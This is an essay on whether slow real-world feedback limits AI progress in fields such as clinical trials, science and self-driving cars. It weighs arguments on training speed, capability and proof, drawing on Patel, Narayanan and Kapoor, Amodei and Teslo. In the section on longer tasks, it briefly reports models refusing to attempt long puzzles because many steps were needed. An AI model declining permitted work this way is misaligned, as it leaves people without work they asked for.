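Some researchers expect slow feedback to hold AI back for decades in fields such as medicine and public policy. Others expect capable AI to find ways around it. Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up separate claims. Suppose a developer wants a model to choose between two new cancer treatments, and their effect on survival takes five years to show. Slow feedback could limit any of the following:

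- *Training on the outcome.* The developer can't reward the model for five-year survival until five years have passed.
- *Capability.* The model can't become good at choosing between the treatments until then.
- *Proof.* Nobody can be sure that the model is good at it until then.

Slow feedback limits training speed almost by definition. But it doesn't imply a limit on capability, because a model might use older trials and a good understanding of biology to make good choices five years before anyone could prove them right.

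### Arguments for a limit

*The Scale Problem in AI* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a developer who records episodes of a fixed length L and trains a model to predict what happens within them. Episodes of 15 seconds can teach a model how objects push each other around, but not how people organise in long-term politics. Collecting an episode takes as long as the episode lasts, so the time needed to collect training data eventually grows in proportion to L. The post therefore suggests that the timescale AI can handle might grow only as fast as time passes. It adds that growth could be faster at first, because in 2022 this wait did not yet seem to be limiting developers.

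The length of a training run sets a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. If a model answers a one-year question at the start of a nine-month run, the run ends before the outcome is known, so the developer would have to save the question for the next model.

Some answers take much longer than a year to check. In an essay from spring 2026, Patel describes scientific theories that could not be decisively tested for decades or centuries. For example, if the Earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly during the year. Ancient Athenians dismissed the theory partly because they saw no such shift, and nobody measured it until 1838. When Copernicus revived the theory in 1543, his model predicted the planets' movements less accurately than the Earth-centred one, so a reward for accuracy would have favoured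 the wrong theory.

The same kind of reasoning can also succeed in one case and fail in another. Astronomers explained an oddity in Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the oddity in 1915. Patel concludes that developers can't easily build an RL loop for big conceptual breakthroughs.

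In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel makes a different argument, about how many training loops AI would need. A biologist had described examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one, and an AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answers that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for how one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for that laboratory's next small task. He argues that human workers are valuable because they can learn such tasks without a training pipeline.

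The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the chess program AlphaZero with self-driving cars in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But this took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round.

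Narayanan and Kapoor expect other industries to need their own feedback loops. Much of what organisations know isn't written down, and privacy concerns discourage them from sharing data, so AI may have to learn complex tasks separately in each organisation. They see hard limits on learning from experiments on people, such as drug tests and economic policies, because societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers expand such experiments quickly. They are mainly concerned with how soon AI will change the economy, and they say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

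### What a delay is made of

A delay can have up to three parts. The *physical minimum* is the time the process itself takes, such as the time cells take to grow or a disease takes to return. *Queueing and handling* is the time people spend finding patients, waiting for machines, preparing samples and processing data. *Institutional rules* add time for approvals and reviews, and limit what people may test and how fast they may expand a test.

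Speeding up one part helps only until the others dominate. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse reduces the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if a share f of the delay is fixed and the rest becomes s times as fast,

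speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

In Ginkgo's protein experiment, the 20-hour reaction took about 3% of a monthly round. Making everything else ten times as fast would make the round about eight times as fast. A cancer trial might need two years for recruitment, five for follow-up and one for review. A tenfold speedup in recruitment and review would shorten the total only from 8 years to 5.3.

The arguments for a limit rely on different parts of the delay:

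| Argument | What it relies on | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range skills need long episodes (*The Scale Problem in AI*) | Physical minimum | Models that learn long-range skills from short episodes or written records |
| Theories can wait centuries for a test (Patel) | Partly handling, such as building better telescopes, but mostly disagreement about what makes a theory good | A reliable early sign that a theory is promising |
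| Each small task needs its own training loop (Patel) | Handling: the work of setting up each loop | Models that learn a new task from instructions or a few examples |
| Real-world learning is slow (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Institutional rules, and handling in each organisation | Safer tests, shared data or different rules |

A wait that looks physical may also depend on money. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that final-stage trials of osteoporosis drugs typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers need enough of them to compare the groups. The number of fractures depends roughly on the number of patients multiplied by the number of years, so four times as many patients could provide the same number in about a quarter of the time. But these trials already cost between $500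 million and $1 billion, and a drug needs some time to strengthen bones.

Researchers could shorten the wait further by measuring bone density instead of counting fractures. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate endpoint for these trials. She attributes the slow progress to scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process rather than to scientific difficulty. Rules also affect how soon a trial can start. In Australia, sponsors of most early trials need an ethics committee's approval but only have to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that trial sites there can start giving patients a drug about twice as soon as sites in the United States.

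### What intelligence can speed up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Biological processes in cells and animals happen at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones, so a large project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that greater intelligence can't reduce. Intelligence also can't make up for missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.

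Amodei thinks intelligence can get around many of these limits in the long run. Researchers might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or AI might help improve the system for running clinical trials. Amodei expects much of the benefit in biology to come from broadly useful techniques such as gene editing, and guesses that a much larger number of talented researchers could discover such techniques at least ten times as fast. On this view, a mouse study can't finish faster than the mice's biology allows, but a different experiment might answer the same question sooner.

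In a later interview with Patel, Amodei speculated that clinical trials might take only a year once AI could design better drugs. Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug doesn't make it easier to recruit patients, and side effects still take time to appear. Better drugs could shorten some trials, though. A drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients, by the sample-size formula used for A/B tests, which reduces the time needed for recruitment but not for following up each patient. Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming, but doesn't consider this a general solution.

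Teslo also distinguishes trials that mainly produce new knowledge from trials that mainly confirm that a drug works. Trials of the first kind are small and early, and researchers can complete them fairly quickly. AI systems for drug discovery have learned mostly from data on cells and animals, so faster early trials would give them human data they lack. The confirming trials are large and provide less new information for training, but regulators need them as proof.

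*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a fast thinker could shorten the wait for feedback by thinking harder about existing data, running many quick but unreliable tests at once, or combining several tests into one experiment. The thinker could also avoid a test by building something that works whichever theory is right. The book's website gives the example of GPS satellites, which engineers equipped to keep time with or without Einstein's corrections.

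Its main historical example is the Human Genome Project. The project was due to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but scientists finished it two years early and $300 million under budget. They mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years, using better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that people can speed up handling, but weaker evidence that they can shorten physical waits, because reading DNA doesn't require waiting for an organism to grow or a disease to develop.

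The website also argues that the eight-year wait to test general relativity during the 1919 eclipse didn't hold up science, because Einstein's theory already explained Mercury's orbit and careful thinkers could see that it was right. But the eight years are counted from a 1911 prediction, made before the theory was complete, that gave only half the correct bending of starlight. Einstein corrected it in 1915 without any eclipse measurement, which supports the website's point that thinking can replace some experiments. Still, an eclipse measurement before then could have exposed the mistake.

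Patel's argument also cites Mercury's orbit, which astronomers couldn't explain for decades. But they had measured the orbit long before 1915, and the measurement confirmed Einstein's theory as soon as the theory existed. The delay was due to the lack of a theory rather than slow feedback. In the same way, a developer could backtest a new model's hypotheses on old measurements.

People building laboratories for AI are less confident that thinking can replace experiments. In *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* (The Cognitive Revolution, October 2025), Cubuk of Periodic Labs said that even the smartest people need many attempts, and that someone shut in a room and unable to experiment wouldn't discover anything important. Fedus cited a physical property whose published values differed by many orders of magnitude. A model trained on those values can learn how widely they vary,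 but only a new measurement can show which is right.

They are more optimistic about handling materials. One of their methods is mixing and heating powders, and Cubuk says a robot about as capable as an airport coffee machine could do it. Buteau, who has collected Fedus's public remarks, reports that Periodic spends more of its capital on computing than on its laboratories. This suggests a well-funded company could add laboratory equipment if too few experiments were holding back its training.

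Robots can also work while people sleep, so a laboratory can run 168 hours a week instead of 40, or about four times as many. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run experiments around the clock, though its title suggests that people still have to repair them. Longer hours don't remove the physical minimum on how long an experiment takes. In a reply to Amodei, Transformer objects that cells take time to divide, mice take time to reproduce, and people can take a lifetime to fall ill and recover.

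Faster experiments help most when researchers agree on what to measure. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* discusses directed evolution, in which scientists repeatedly alter a protein and keep the versions that work best. The method doesn't extend to research whose goal nobody can express as a measurement, such as Copernicus's. Quicker measurements of the planets in 1543 would only have shown sooner that the older, Earth-centered model was more accurate than his. A reader of Patel's essay similarly says that reinforcement learning needs a fixed objective, while scientists argue about what the objective should be.

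Patel also notes that astronomers made progress long before anyone measured the shift in the stars. They relied on judgement that nobody has fully explained. People therefore became good at choosing theories even though the test came late, but it is unclear how a developer would train a model to do the same.

### Longer tasks without longer waits

If slow feedback were already a tight limit, progress might be expected to slow as models took on longer tasks. But in April 2026, Patel wrote in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* that progress had remained fast and was perhaps even speeding up. Patel offered a prize for the best answers to a set of questions, one of which was why progress hadn't slowed. A slowdown had been expected because a model might have to do days of work before earning a single reward, and because developers couldn't keep multiplying the computing power they spent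 on RL.

In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke suggests three possible answers. Developers may have become much more efficient, since fixing one bug in the training software can save a lot of computing. Progress may have slowed unnoticed, because people find it hard to judge a model about as intelligent as they are. And some gains may come from traits such as persistence. In one well-known test, models failed long puzzles because they saw that hundreds of steps were needed and refused to try.

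12 Grams of Carbon's *Why is AI still scaling?* credits AI progress more to better pretraining, data and product design than to RL. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) emphasises computing power. Both computing power and the length of tasks that models can complete have grown exponentially since 2019. These explanations are compatible, but neither source measures how much progress slow feedback prevented.

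*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2026) offers an explanation that directly challenges the idea that long tasks need long training episodes. It shows that a small improvement on each step can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. Suppose every step has the same chance p of success, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, so the longest task that the model completes half the time has

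n = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. A developer could achieve that tenfold increase by training only on single steps. But this works only if each step can be judged separately. A company can carry out every step of a plan correctly and still fail because the plan was wrong.

The missing slowdown is also weaker evidence about slow feedback than it seems. Whitfill and colleagues use METR's measure, which defines a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, not by how long the developer waits for the result. If a model works ten times as fast as a person, an eight-hour programming task takes it 48 minutes, and tests can then mark the work in seconds. Progress on such tasks doesn't show that a model could learn just as quickly from outcomes that take a year.

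### Whether skill carries over from fast domains

Developers may not need many slow outcomes if models can learn the necessary skills elsewhere. In one version of this argument, described in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a model that becomes superhuman at coding may develop general skills, such as planning and managing its own work, that let it improve quickly in other areas without much feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies instead that each advance has to wait until people have widely adopted the previous one.

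*The Scale Problem in AI* suggests ways for models to learn about long periods from short examples. Some long events are many short ones in sequence, so a model that understands what happens to a passenger when a train moves can work out most of a long train journey. Models can also learn from text, in which writers describe years of events in a few sentences and pick out what mattered. A commenter on the post adds that a stock-market AI trained on centuries of data could draw on far more crashes than any human trader has lived through.

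Another commenter argues that even short tasks can reward long-range understanding. If a model has 15 minutes to persuade someone, it helps to know about that person's job, family and plans. The post's author replies that a model still can't learn from a short episode about things that don't change or can't be observed during it. A third participant thinks that some lessons of running a company never appear in short episodes. Written histories may help teach those lessons, although, like other business records, they don't show what would have happened if the company had acted differently.

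Patel doubts that current models can transfer their skills widely enough. AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which Patel argues would be pointless if the models were about to learn such things on the job. But as Patel acknowledges, teaching a common skill once may be cheaper than having every copy learn it separately, so companies could have reason to pay for this training even if skills do transfer.

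A reader of Patel's essay suggests that running many copies of an AI could make up for its slow learning. Suppose a person needs a year to learn a job and a model needs 1,000 times as much experience. Ten thousand copies, working at human speed and sharing what they learn, would collect that much experience in about five weeks. The reader makes an exception for winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Extra copies can't shorten the wait either if clients' results take a year to appear. Patel also expects diminishing returns, because the millionth copy of an AI consultant would probably see little that the others had missed.

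Forecasting provides some evidence that skills transfer. The best bots now match professional forecasters, mostly by using general models that, as far as is publicly known, weren't trained to forecast. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. A tie is consistent with that prediction, but the bots caught up within about a year, without the long real-world training loop that self-driving cars needed.

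These results still don't show that training on code caused the improvement. General models also learned from more text, and developers gave forecasting bots better research tools. To isolate the effect, a developer could train two copies of a model that differ only in how much RL on code they receive, then compare their forecasts. The evidence also covers only short-range forecasts.

### Why proof is harder to speed up

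Even after a model has learned a skill, proving it may take time. Osteoporosis researchers can test drugs on rats whose ovaries have been removed, which causes bone loss like that after menopause. The rats' responses predict human responses unusually well. Teslo reports that 83.7% of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of about 57.8% across all diseases. A developer could therefore train a model on rat results without waiting years for data on human fractures. But about one in six final-stage osteoporosis trials still fails, so regulators have good reason to require the trials.

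Proof may also require more risk than society will accept. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles of driving without a fatal crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to cover that distance. A fleet of 30,000 would take less than three months, but the company would have to put 30,000 unproven cars on the road. Simulated driving could help train the cars without this danger, but the company would still need real driving to show that the simulation was accurate.

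Late results can also slow training, because a developer who can't yet tell which of two models makes better five-year forecasts may build on the worse one.

The cost and delay of proof also affect which problems people work on. Osteoporosis has a good animal test, but Teslo counts only two drugs for it in late-stage development, and blames the size and length of the trials. She also cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that about 92% of US approvals for blood cancers relied on early surrogate measures, compared with about half for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. If AI developers respond to the same incentives, they will put more money into fields with quick results, and models may lag in slow fields partly because fewer people have tried to train them there.
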